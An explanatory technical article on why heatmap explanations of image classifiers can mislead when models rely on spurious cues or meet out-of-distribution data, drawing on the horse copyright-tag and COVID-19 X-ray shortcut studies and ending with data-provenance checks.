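# Spurious Explanations of Image Classifiers Caused by Out-of-Distribution and Non-I.I.D. Data

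## Image classifiers, their explanations and the i.i.d. assumption

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as horse, car or boat, or in a hospital, pneumonia and no pneumonia. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody set by hand, so people who have to act on the output usually want to know why a picture got its label. The most common explanation is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that most influenced the label. A heatmap can look sensible and still mislead. It may highlight the horse even though the classifier depends on a spurious cue, an image feature that goes with a label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. Or the picture may be so unlike the training pictures that the training gives no basis for classifying it. An explanation is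 spurious if it matches what a person expects but the decision, or the classifier behind it, has one of these two defects.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, typically between 0 and 255. In the opening example of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, a classifier takes those 3,072 numbers and outputs ten scores, one per category. Practitioners call these scores logits, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

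The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, with separate weights and a separate constant for each category. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give an example with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, which gives a score of −96.8. "Dog" scores 437.9 and "ship" 60.75 (the slide's figure of 61.95 leaves out the constant), so the label is "dog". A neural network stacks many such weighted sums in layers and applies a nonlinear function after each layer, most often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Without these functions, the network would be equivalent to the simple classifier above. In a convolutional network, the type used in most work on heatmaps, a layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position, so one set of weights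 can respond to an ear anywhere in the picture.

A formula called softmax converts the scores $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, since only the differences matter. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the listed categories, with none left for "none of these". A category's probability can also rise only because the other categories' scores fell. For that reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw scores to visualise what a network responds to.

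Training sets the network's weights, starting from random values and using a large set of correctly labelled pictures. Simonyan and colleagues used 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. The training program computes the probabilities for a batch of pictures and measures the loss, a number that is large when the correct label got a low probability. It then uses calculus to find which small change in each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and goes on to the next batch. Relying on any pattern of pixels that goes along with the label "horse" lowers the loss, even if the pattern is not part of a horse. When several patterns would work, networks tend to rely on the easy ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists background textures, colour casts and watermarks among the common examples.

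### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers normally keep some labelled images out of training and report how many of them the classifier gets right. Treating this score as a forecast of performance in use assumes that the images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every image, in training and in use, comes separately from one unchanging source. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-world assumption. If it holds, ordinary sampling statistics imply that a classifier that gets 95% of 10,000 held-out images right should get 95% right in use, give or take about half a percentage point.

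The i.i.d. assumption fails if the distribution of images changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. It also fails if the images aren't independent, as with two hundred photographs taken in one afternoon at a riding school. If some of those photographs are used for training and the rest are held out for testing, the accuracy figure partly measures how well the classifier recognises details specific to that afternoon.

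Held-out accuracy can be correct for the source of the data even when that source is unusual. If one photographer's watermark appears on many horse pictures in a collection, a random split puts watermarked horses on both sides, and a classifier that depends on the watermark still scores well on the held-out images. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that cross-validation, which repeats the split many times, also fails to detect such classifiers whenever the cue is present in both parts. The i.i.d. assumption holds within the collection but fails when the classifier is used on images from elsewhere.

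A distribution shift is any difference between the source of the training images and the source of the images the classifier receives in use. An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training images or would be very unlikely to come from their source. Distinguishing three kinds of shift helps when reading explanations.

Images from new classes are the clearest case of out-of-distribution data. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user uploads a selfie to a food classifier. Softmax divides 100% of the probability among the dishes, but the classifier should give no label.

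Images can change in appearance, for example because of blur or a different camera, while their categories stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system deployed at night, where the objects are of familiar kinds but the system should be expected to perform worse on them. The classifier should still give these images the correct label.

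Changes in the correlation between context and label are the hardest to notice. Delzer and Bender cite a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. At a hospital where the markers and the disease are correlated differently, the detector will still make mistakes, even though each X-ray may look ordinary. The usual terminology obscures this case a little. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in which images occur, $P(X)$, while the correct label for a given image, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. A change of markers fits that definition, since a radiologist would read the lungs the same way as before. But the detector relied on the marker, and the probability of pneumonia given the marker alone has changed.

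### The families of explanation

Most explanations of image classifiers are feature attributions, which score each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the output. The scores form a heatmap when drawn over the image. Attribution methods use different definitions of contribution.

To make a gradient map, Simonyan and colleagues computed how fast the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly, and took the size of that rate as the pixel's importance. The map requires only a single backward pass through the network. However, it describes only how the score behaves very close to the image, so it can miss inputs that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero,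 so the method assigns $x$ no importance, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients is their repair. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, for images usually plain black, fades the real image $x$ in, and accumulates the gradient of the output $F$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

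In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope of one half times the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the average.

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid for each of many learned patterns, showing where in the image that pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the result as a coarse localization map, which in practice is a soft blob over a region of the image.

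Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score at the output and hands it back layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ distributes its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ below it in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Under LRP's basic rule, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the classifier's output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every possible image can receive different LRP maps, which is a problem if the map is meant to explain what the classifier does.

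LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It relies on masking, which means hiding part of an image, for instance with black or blur, to see how the output changes. LIME cuts the image into patches, masks many random combinations of them, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes this as learning an interpretable model locally around one prediction. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing out a joint cost. It is computed by switching the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, so any practical version has to approximate this average. Both methods also run the classifier on partly hidden images, which may be of a kind absent from its training data.

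These methods can disagree even when none of them is faulty. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, called the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

Concept scores explain a classifier in terms of human concepts rather than pixels. The analyst collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that do not, finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them, and measures how much the class score changes along that direction. The result, such as "the zebra score is sensitive to stripes", can apply to a whole class of images, but the method only tests concepts the analyst has already thought of.

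### The horse and the copyright tag

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small texture measurements over the image and takes a weighted sum of the summary. They performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks true horses above everything else, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

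LRP heatmaps told them apart. For the neural network the relevance lay on the horse. For the Fisher vector classifier nearly all of it lay in the bottom left corner, where a close look turned up a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. They edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. They pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the classifier detected one. The neural network's verdict on the horse stayed virtually the same with the tag gone. (Retellings sometimes make the neural network the culprit. In this story it was the control.)

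They estimate that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, because nobody looks through ten thousand photographs one by one. They attribute the reliance on the tag partly to the classifier's design and partly to the small, rather uniform dataset. The classifier summarises eight areas of the image separately, so a mark that always appears in the same corner gets its own set of weights. The neural network had already been trained on ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied, before it was used on PASCAL VOC. Later in the paper, they group heatmaps automatically to look for other oddities.

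A classifier that gets right answers by using a spurious cue is called a Clever Hans classifier, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The line between spurious and genuine cues is not always clear. The same Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Water has some real connection to boats, but the copyright tag was linked to horses only by the way someone had assembled the collection.

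### Faithful and plausible

People discovered the tag because the heatmap looked wrong. This fortunate case shows why faithful explanations need to be distinguished from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it correctly shows what the classifier used for this decision, and plausible if it matches what a person expects the classifier to use, even if it is not faithful. The heatmap with its hot corner was faithful but very implausible.

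Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for systems that process language, and it applies to images with little change. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who mistakes the explanation of a reoffending forecast for the reasoning that produced it. They also argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier would already understand the classifier and would not need the explanation. Improvement in users' decisions is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make good decisions even though every explanation would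 be false.

Only indirect evidence remains, and its strength varies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

### Two kinds of spurious explanation

A user can draw a false conclusion from a faithful heatmap. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes a user who receives a horse classifier with the copyright-tag flaw from another company and checks it on a small set of their own pictures, none of which has a tag. The classifier labels the horses correctly, and every heatmap highlights the animal. When the classifier is later used on a cat picture with a tag, it labels the picture "horse".

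The heatmaps were correct. In LRP and related methods, a neuron's relevance is proportional to its activation, so a neuron that responds to copyright tags gets zero relevance on a picture without one. This is right, because the neuron played no part in classifying that picture. The mistake was to conclude that the classifier recognises horses because this one decision rested on the horse. To avoid it, the user needed a picture with a tag rather than a better explanation method.

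In other cases the map is wrong about what drove the decision. Suppose the class score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-t) + 0.1h$, where the flat-topped function from before represents a tag detector with strength $t$, and $h$ is the strength of a weak horse detector. A picture with $t = 2$ and $h = 1$ scores 1.1, of which the tag contributes 1. The gradient is 0 for the tag and 0.1 for the horse. A gradient map would therefore highlight the horse and leave the corner with the copyright tag blank, although the tag accounts for about nine-tenths of the score. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, attributes 1 to the tag and 0.1 to the horse. This time the tag was in the picture, and the remedy is to use a different explanation method.

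A plausible heatmap can mislead because of the training data, the input image or the explanation method. The training data may tie a label to a spurious cue, the input may be unlike anything the classifier was trained on, and the explanation method may misreport the decision or run the classifier on unnatural images that it generates. These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. An obvious test is to scramble the highlighted pixels and see whether the score drops, but it may drop simply because the network was not trained on scrambled images. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no experimental test that separated the side effects of altering the image from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they relied on axioms instead.

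## Finding out what the training data taught the classifier

An invented classifier with only two inputs is enough to see how training comes to favour a spurious cue. One input, *shape*, measures how much the animal's outline resembles a horse. The other, *tag*, is 1 if the picture has a copyright tag and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier computes

$$\text{horse logit} = 2 \times \text{shape} + 3 \times \text{tag} - 2.5$$

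and labels the picture "horse" if the logit is positive.

An untagged horse with a shape value of 1.5 scores 3.0 + 0 − 2.5 = 0.5, so it gets the right label. For a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero credits each input with its weight times its value. Shape gets 3.0 and the tag gets 0, so the explanation is faithful and looks right. A tagged cat with a shape value of 0.2 scores 0.4 + 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.9, so the classifier labels it a horse, with higher confidence than for the real horse.

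### Why training rewards the tag

With two categories, horse and not horse, the probability of "horse" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{logit}})$. After each picture, training changes each weight in proportion to

$$(y - p) \times \text{input value},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a horse and 0 for anything else. Suppose that a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag and no other picture does, roughly as in the PASCAL VOC collection. Then every tagged picture pushes the tag's weight up. Nothing ever pushes it down, because an untagged picture has an input value of 0 and leaves that weight alone. Shape has a harder time. Cats have a little of it too, and each cat pushes its weight down slightly.

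Once the classifier relies on the tag, it also learns shape more slowly, because tagged horses change the shape weight very little. A tagged horse with a shape value of 1.5 has a logit of 3.5 and a probability of 0.97, so $y - p$ is only 0.03. For the same horse without the tag, $y - p$ is 0.38. The tagged picture therefore changes the shape weight about a thirteenth as much as the untagged one.

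As with the photographer's watermark, testing on held-out pictures from the same collection doesn't expose the problem. The classifier correctly labels tagged horses (3.5), untagged horses (0.5) and untagged cats (−2.1), and a better classifier without the tag term would assign the same labels. The better classifier could even have lower validation accuracy. A tagged horse seen from behind might have a shape value of only 1.0, which gives a score of 2.5 with the tag term and −0.5 without it. A developer who chooses the classifier with the higher validation accuracy would then choose the flawed one.

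Real networks show the same preference for cues that are easy to fit. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked small pictures in pairs. The bottom picture, for instance a coat or a dress, was the one to classify, and the top picture was a spurious cue that matched the label perfectly during training. They measured how hard each kind of picture is by its prediction depth. At every layer, an image gets a provisional label by majority vote among the training images with the most similar activations, and the prediction depth is the layer after which this label stops changing. Handwritten zeros and ones had an average depth of 2.2, coats and dresses 3.9, and airplanes and cars 6.8.

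They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on different pairings. With airplanes and cars on top, the network reached 99.12% accuracy on validation images and still got 98.95% when they blanked out the top half, so it had learned to tell coats from dresses. With digits on top, it reached 99.95%, but blanking out the digits brought it down to 50.75%, about what guessing would give. (A blank top half is itself an unnatural input, but it barely lowered the accuracy of the network that had learned to use the bottom half.) Both kinds of top half predicted the label perfectly, but the network came to depend on the top half only when it was easier to classify than the clothes.

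How easy a cue is to learn depends on the network as well as the data. In another of their examples, even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits have it in the bottom right. A fully connected network, which has separate weights for each pixel position, uses the patch, but a network that cuts the image into pieces and ignores where each piece came from cannot. The outcome can also vary between training runs. When the cue was a white patch on one class of Japanese characters, accuracy without the cue averaged 68.78% over four runs, with a spread of 20 points.

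Murali and colleagues propose plotting prediction depths during training as an early warning. A peak at shallow depths means that the first layers already determine the predictions for many images. In their experiments, the peak appeared within two epochs (passes through the training data). A genuinely easy task produces the same peak, so the peak is a reason to check for spurious features but not evidence enough that the classifier has learned them.

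### Building a test that isn't i.i.d.

The researchers could blank out the cue because they had put it there. *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (He, Shen and Cui, 2019) introduces NICO, a dataset of ordinary photographs in which the likely cues have their own labels. Each of its nearly 25,000 images has an object label, such as "dog" or "boat", and a context label, such as "on beach" or "in cage". There are 19 object classes, with nine or ten contexts each. Most contexts are backgrounds, but some are attributes of the object, such as "white" or "running".

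When images are labeled by both object and context, an experimenter can control how much the test images differ from the training images. A random split that ignores context is nearly i.i.d. In a proportional split, every context occurs in both the training and test sets, but in different proportions. In a compositional split, some contexts occur only in the test set. An adversarial split is the harshest. For example, snow appears only with animals other than horses during training, and then the test horses stand in snow.

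He, Shen and Cui measure the departure for each class $C$ with what they call the Non-I.I.D. Index:

$$NI(C) = \left\| \frac{\overline{g(X^C_{\text{train}})} - \overline{g(X^C_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma(g(X^C))} \right\|_2$$

Here $g$ is the list of features given by the activations near the end of a trained network. Each feature's shift is its average over the training images of the class minus its average over the test images, divided by its standard deviation. The index is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so two features with shifts of 3 and 4 give an index of 5. On ten animal classes from ImageNet, classes with a higher index had more errors, with a correlation of 0.95.

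A convolutional network that they trained from scratch gave these results on NICO:

| Split | Classes | Index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Animals | 3.85 | 49.6% |
| Random | Vehicles | 3.20 | 63.0% |
| Proportional: one context dominates training 5 to 1, test mix varies | Animals | 4.17–4.53 | 37.2–43.2% |
| Compositional: training has 3 to 7 of the contexts, test has all | Vehicles | 4.13–4.34 | 40.6–44.0% |
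| Combined: test has only unseen contexts | Vehicles | 4.44–4.90 | 33.7–37.1% |

Accuracy on vehicles drops from 63.0% to 37.1% when every test context is new, and to 33.7% when one context also dominates the training images. Part of the first drop may be due to training set size, which wasn't necessarily the same in the two experiments. The network is small by today's standards and its images were only 64 pixels wide, so the differences in accuracy matter more than the accuracies themselves. He and colleagues designed a method to reduce the network's reliance on context by giving some training images more weight than others, but it recovered only one to two percentage points on the hardest split.

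A random split is i.i.d. by construction, yet its index is 3.85 for animals. They attribute this to the varied, cluttered photographs in NICO. Another likely contributor is that the network fits its own training images more closely than new ones, which shifts the averages even when both sets come from the same source. Either way, 3.85 is the baseline for the other animal splits, and values from two different networks can't be compared.

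### A handful of images can be enough

A tag on a fifth of the horse pictures gives a classifier many examples from which to learn a spurious rule. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) looked for the smallest number of examples that would be enough. They took three standard collections of 50,000 or 60,000 tiny images (handwritten digits, clothing, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10) and added a fixed pattern to 1, 3, 5, 10 or more training images of one class. Three of the seven patterns were small marks, three were random noise over the whole image at increasing strength, and one imitated the strokes of a different digit.

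After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the probability of the target class rose noticeably:

$$f_{\text{target}}(x \text{ with pattern}) - f_{\text{target}}(x) > \frac{1}{\text{number of classes}}$$

The spurious score is the share of test images that pass this threshold. For the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly when the number of altered images went from zero to three, in all six reported combinations of dataset and target class. In some cases, a single altered image among 60,000 had a measurable effect.

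The more a pattern changed the pixels, the more easily the networks learned it, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 on the three datasets. Strong noise over the whole image changes the pixels much more than a mark in the corner does. Only fully connected networks learned the most visible of the small marks from fewer than 100 examples. A simple convolutional network needed somewhat more, and the deeper convolutional networks (ResNets and VGG16) didn't learn it. The number of weights didn't explain the difference, since VGG16 has 134 million, about 500 times as many as the smallest ResNet in the comparison, and was slightly less affected. The alarming numbers therefore apply best to cues that cover the whole picture, such as a scanner's noise or a colour cast, and less well to something like a copyright tag.

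Accuracy on normal test images barely revealed the problem. It stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% for all the CIFAR-10 networks, whether they were trained on no altered images or a thousand. The harm showed up when the researchers added the pattern to test images from other classes. Once the training data included about 10 to 100 altered images, accuracy on these test images began to fall further than it did for a network trained on none.

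A classifier can learn natural cues from nearly as few examples. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on NICO++, a later dataset in the style of NICO, with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They removed every training image with a certain context, such as autumn, and then put back a few autumn images from just one class, such as airplanes. They then measured how many autumn images of other things the network labeled as airplanes. Ten images, around 0.02% of the training set, had a significant effect in five of nine trials. With dim light or grass as the context, 100 images were enough in every trial. They also cite a face classifier whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and which gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher probability for anyone in front of pink.

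The same paper offers a reason, based on a simplified linear model. A pattern's influence rises steeply as soon as it appears in any training images, provided it is strong compared with the natural variation in the same pixels. A stamp or a logo looks the same in every picture, so it meets this condition more easily than a horse does. The effect is also hard to remove afterwards. Training for 70 more epochs without the altered images left the scores about as high as before.

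### COVID-19 in the X-rays, or the hospital

In early 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so researchers collected positive images from one place and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a training set. Its 408 positive X-rays came from a public GitHub collection assembled from figures in scientific papers and other web sources. Its 112,120 negative X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These negative X-rays may still show any of the 14 other kinds of finding that the NIH collection records.

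When all the images with a diagnosis come from one source and all the images without it come from another, any difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly, whether it is the style of the letters that mark left and right, the cropping or the way patients stood. This has been called worst-case confounding. A network can then score well by recognising which source an image came from.

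Researchers at the Allen School, a computer science school, trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that was popular for X-rays. It performed very well on held-out images from the same sources as its training data, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. In an article (2021), the school reported this as accuracy falling by half, which is slightly imprecise because the researchers measured how well the network ranks positive images above negative ones. On that scale, guessing scores 0.5 rather than zero.

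They also ruled out some less troubling explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same gap, so an overly complex model did not cause it. The gap also persisted when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the GitHub images came from publications and might have shown more severe disease, while a Spanish patient could have a positive laboratory test and clear lungs.

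The heatmaps came from a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Some highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Others highlighted the left-right markers, the bottom corners of the image or only the diaphragm. Joseph Janizek, one of the lead authors, warns in the Allen School article that such a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many.

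The researchers tested whether the markers mattered by swapping them between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the marker on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. In a negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from single images, so they show that the network can depend on such cues but not how often it does.

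The classifier could also have learned from genuine signs of disease. Another network, trained to redraw negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, made the lungs more opaque, as real disease does, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

Taking the positive and negative images from more similar sources helped less than expected. In a second training set, both came from the Valencia region and had been published by the same team. Networks trained on this set also did well on test images from the same sources and badly on images from elsewhere. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

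The accuracy a network keeps at a new hospital may still not come from signs of disease. A network can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, and whether the beam entered from the front or the back, even at hospitals absent from its training data. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, relying on it raises the network's score on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is the strongest reason in the case not to treat a good result at a second hospital as proof that a network detects disease.

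Even a heatmap that stays on the lungs doesn't rule out dataset bias. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux combined one network that outlines the lungs with another that classifies the image. Their LRP heatmaps matched areas that radiologists had marked as potentially important, but their experiments also pointed to a bias in the dataset. Both findings can hold because if one hospital's images have higher contrast, the contrast is higher inside the lungs too, and a classifier that depends on it will still produce a plausible heatmap.

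### Cues inherited from pretrained models

Most developers now build a classifier from a pretrained model, a network already trained on a very large number of images, rather than from random weights. They take the model's internal activations for each new image, called the representation, and train a small classifier on them for their own task. The result may therefore also depend on what the pretrained model learned from its earlier training data.

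Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, using another merged set of X-rays with 2,597 negative images from the NIH and 535 images from the GitHub collection. This time the GitHub images included both diagnoses, with 342 positive and 193 negative. The pretrained model was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP with further training on medical images. CLIP learns by matching pictures to their captions.

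The classifier on top reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative test images) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the GitHub images alone, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly found COVID-19 in 40% of the negatives. This error rate was only 14% over the whole test set because 45 of the 70 negatives were NIH images. There were only 25 GitHub negatives, so 40% is about ten mistakes, and the data are compatible with a true rate between 25% and 60%.

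To see what the representation itself contained, they explained similarity rather than a diagnosis. A pretrained model turns two images $x$ and $x'$ into two lists of numbers, $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$, and multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives a similarity score. Their method, BiLRP, divides this score among pairs of image regions:

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

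For each entry $k$, ordinary LRP produces one heatmap per image. The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every region of the first heatmap by every region of the second. A high value for a pair of regions means that together they make the images similar. In the two pairs of COVID-positive X-rays shown, the similarity came from lettering on both images. The calculation doesn't use the diagnoses, so this check can be done before anyone trains a classifier.

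The X-ray experiment can't separate the influence of the pretrained model from that of the merged data, because the merged data would encourage any classifier to recognise the source. The researchers separate the two better with everyday photographs. They trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck on top of several pretrained models, then pasted a logo onto every test image. The accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same picture. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points with SimCLR and didn't fall with Barlow Twins. The truck photographs were the same each time, so the difference comes from the pretrained model.

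The ranking reversed on 16 kinds of fish. Pictures of fish often include the angler, and the similarities that SimCLR and Barlow Twins computed between pictures depended on the person. When the test set contained only pictures with people, balanced across the classes, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. CLIP lost 2.7 points, and a supervised network lost 2.0.

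Kauffmann and colleagues trace these habits to how each model learns. Text and faces help match a picture to its caption, so CLIP's training amplifies those features. A person in the middle of a picture remains in most crops of it, which helps a model trained to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph. More pretraining data of the same kind therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the problem, and every classifier built on the same model may share it.

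These were all ResNet-50 networks, an older convolutional design. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and are common in current models, can also rely on data artefacts. Pahde (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, found this reliance in contemporary vision transformers as well as in VGG16 and ResNet-50. The study used four medical datasets, some with artefacts that the researchers had inserted and some with real ones. Using a newer architecture or a larger pretraining set therefore does not remove the need to inspect the data. Janizek says of the COVID-19 networks, in Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a very sizable one.

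### Checks on the data

Several of these problems would have been visible in a table before any training. A provenance table lists where the images came from and how many of each label every source contributed. For the training part of the merged X-ray set with the pretrained model, it looks like this:

| Source | COVID-19 positive | COVID-19 negative |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 272 | 168 |
| NIH | 0 | 2,552 |

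The zero in the table is a warning sign. It means that no NIH image came from a patient with COVID-19, so a classifier can rule out the disease just by recognising an NIH image. The table for the earlier set of 408 and 112,120 X-rays has two zeros, one in each row, so the source and the diagnosis determine each other completely. Methods that train a network to ignore the source can't help with that set, because they would also make it ignore the diagnosis.

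The table also provides a benchmark, the accuracy of a rule that uses only an image's source. Labelling GitHub images positive and all others negative is correct for all 70 positive test images and 45 of the 70 negative ones, a balanced accuracy of 82%. The classifier's 88.6% is much less impressive by comparison. On the GitHub images alone, the rule scores 50%, the same as guessing, so the classifier's 75.2% there is a fairer indication of what it learned about the disease.

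"Source" should include everything that happened to the image before it reached the classifier. In a factory inspection experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues changed only the software routine that shrinks the photographs. With the original routine, a simple defect detector that compared each picture with its nearest matches in the training set missed 4% of defective products. With the new one it missed 26%, even though the new routine produced better images. If one hospital's pictures pass through different software, the table should record that. Averaging all the images from each source is an easy additional check. DeGrave and colleagues did this for their four X-ray collections, and differences in the markers and borders are visible to the naked eye in the averages.

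A second table counts labels by context, because even in a carefully designed dataset like NICO, classes can be unevenly spread across contexts. Among NICO's ten animal classes, 280 dogs, 165 horses and 50 monkeys have the label "on beach", and the other seven classes have no beach pictures listed. Dogs make up 13% of the animal images but 57% of those labelled "on beach". Training on the whole collection teaches the network that a beach suggests a dog. The counts are approximate, since each image has only one context label and a bird labelled "flying" may well be over a beach.

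The table can only count contexts that somebody has thought to label, and nobody had thought to label the copyright tag. A program can count artefacts that are known but tedious to label by hand. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single artefact, such as unusual sharpness. If a detector's output also separates COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays better than chance, the artefact is a usable cue in that dataset. The detectors found cues in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found none in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

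One of those three was BIMCV, the Spanish source of the positive images in the second training set above, where networks did pick up spurious cues. Both results could be right, because that training set took its negatives from a different collection, and merging a dataset with another can introduce spurious cues that it didn't have before. A detector also finds only the kinds of cues it was trained to find. More general tools can at least narrow the search. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, which computes statistics for a large X-ray collection and suggests a subset for manual review.

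The last check is to split the data by source. The developer holds out a whole hospital, photographer or camera rather than random images, trains on the rest, and repeats this for each source. A cue that exists only at some sources then no longer improves the test results. All the pictures of one patient must also stay on the same side of the split, a precaution that both X-ray studies took.

Splitting the data by source requires each source to have both labels. If all positives come from one source, holding it out leaves no positives to train on, and the only solution is to collect more images. The held-out source also has to differ in the cue. If photographers at two riding schools sell their pictures through the same agency, and the agency tags horse pictures, a classifier that learned the tag from one school's pictures will also score well on the other's. Evaluations should therefore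 report accuracy for each combination of label and context, however few images it has. In the horse example, the combination that matters is tagged pictures of other animals, and if the collection has none, someone has to create them.

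## Reading a heatmap of an out-of-distribution image

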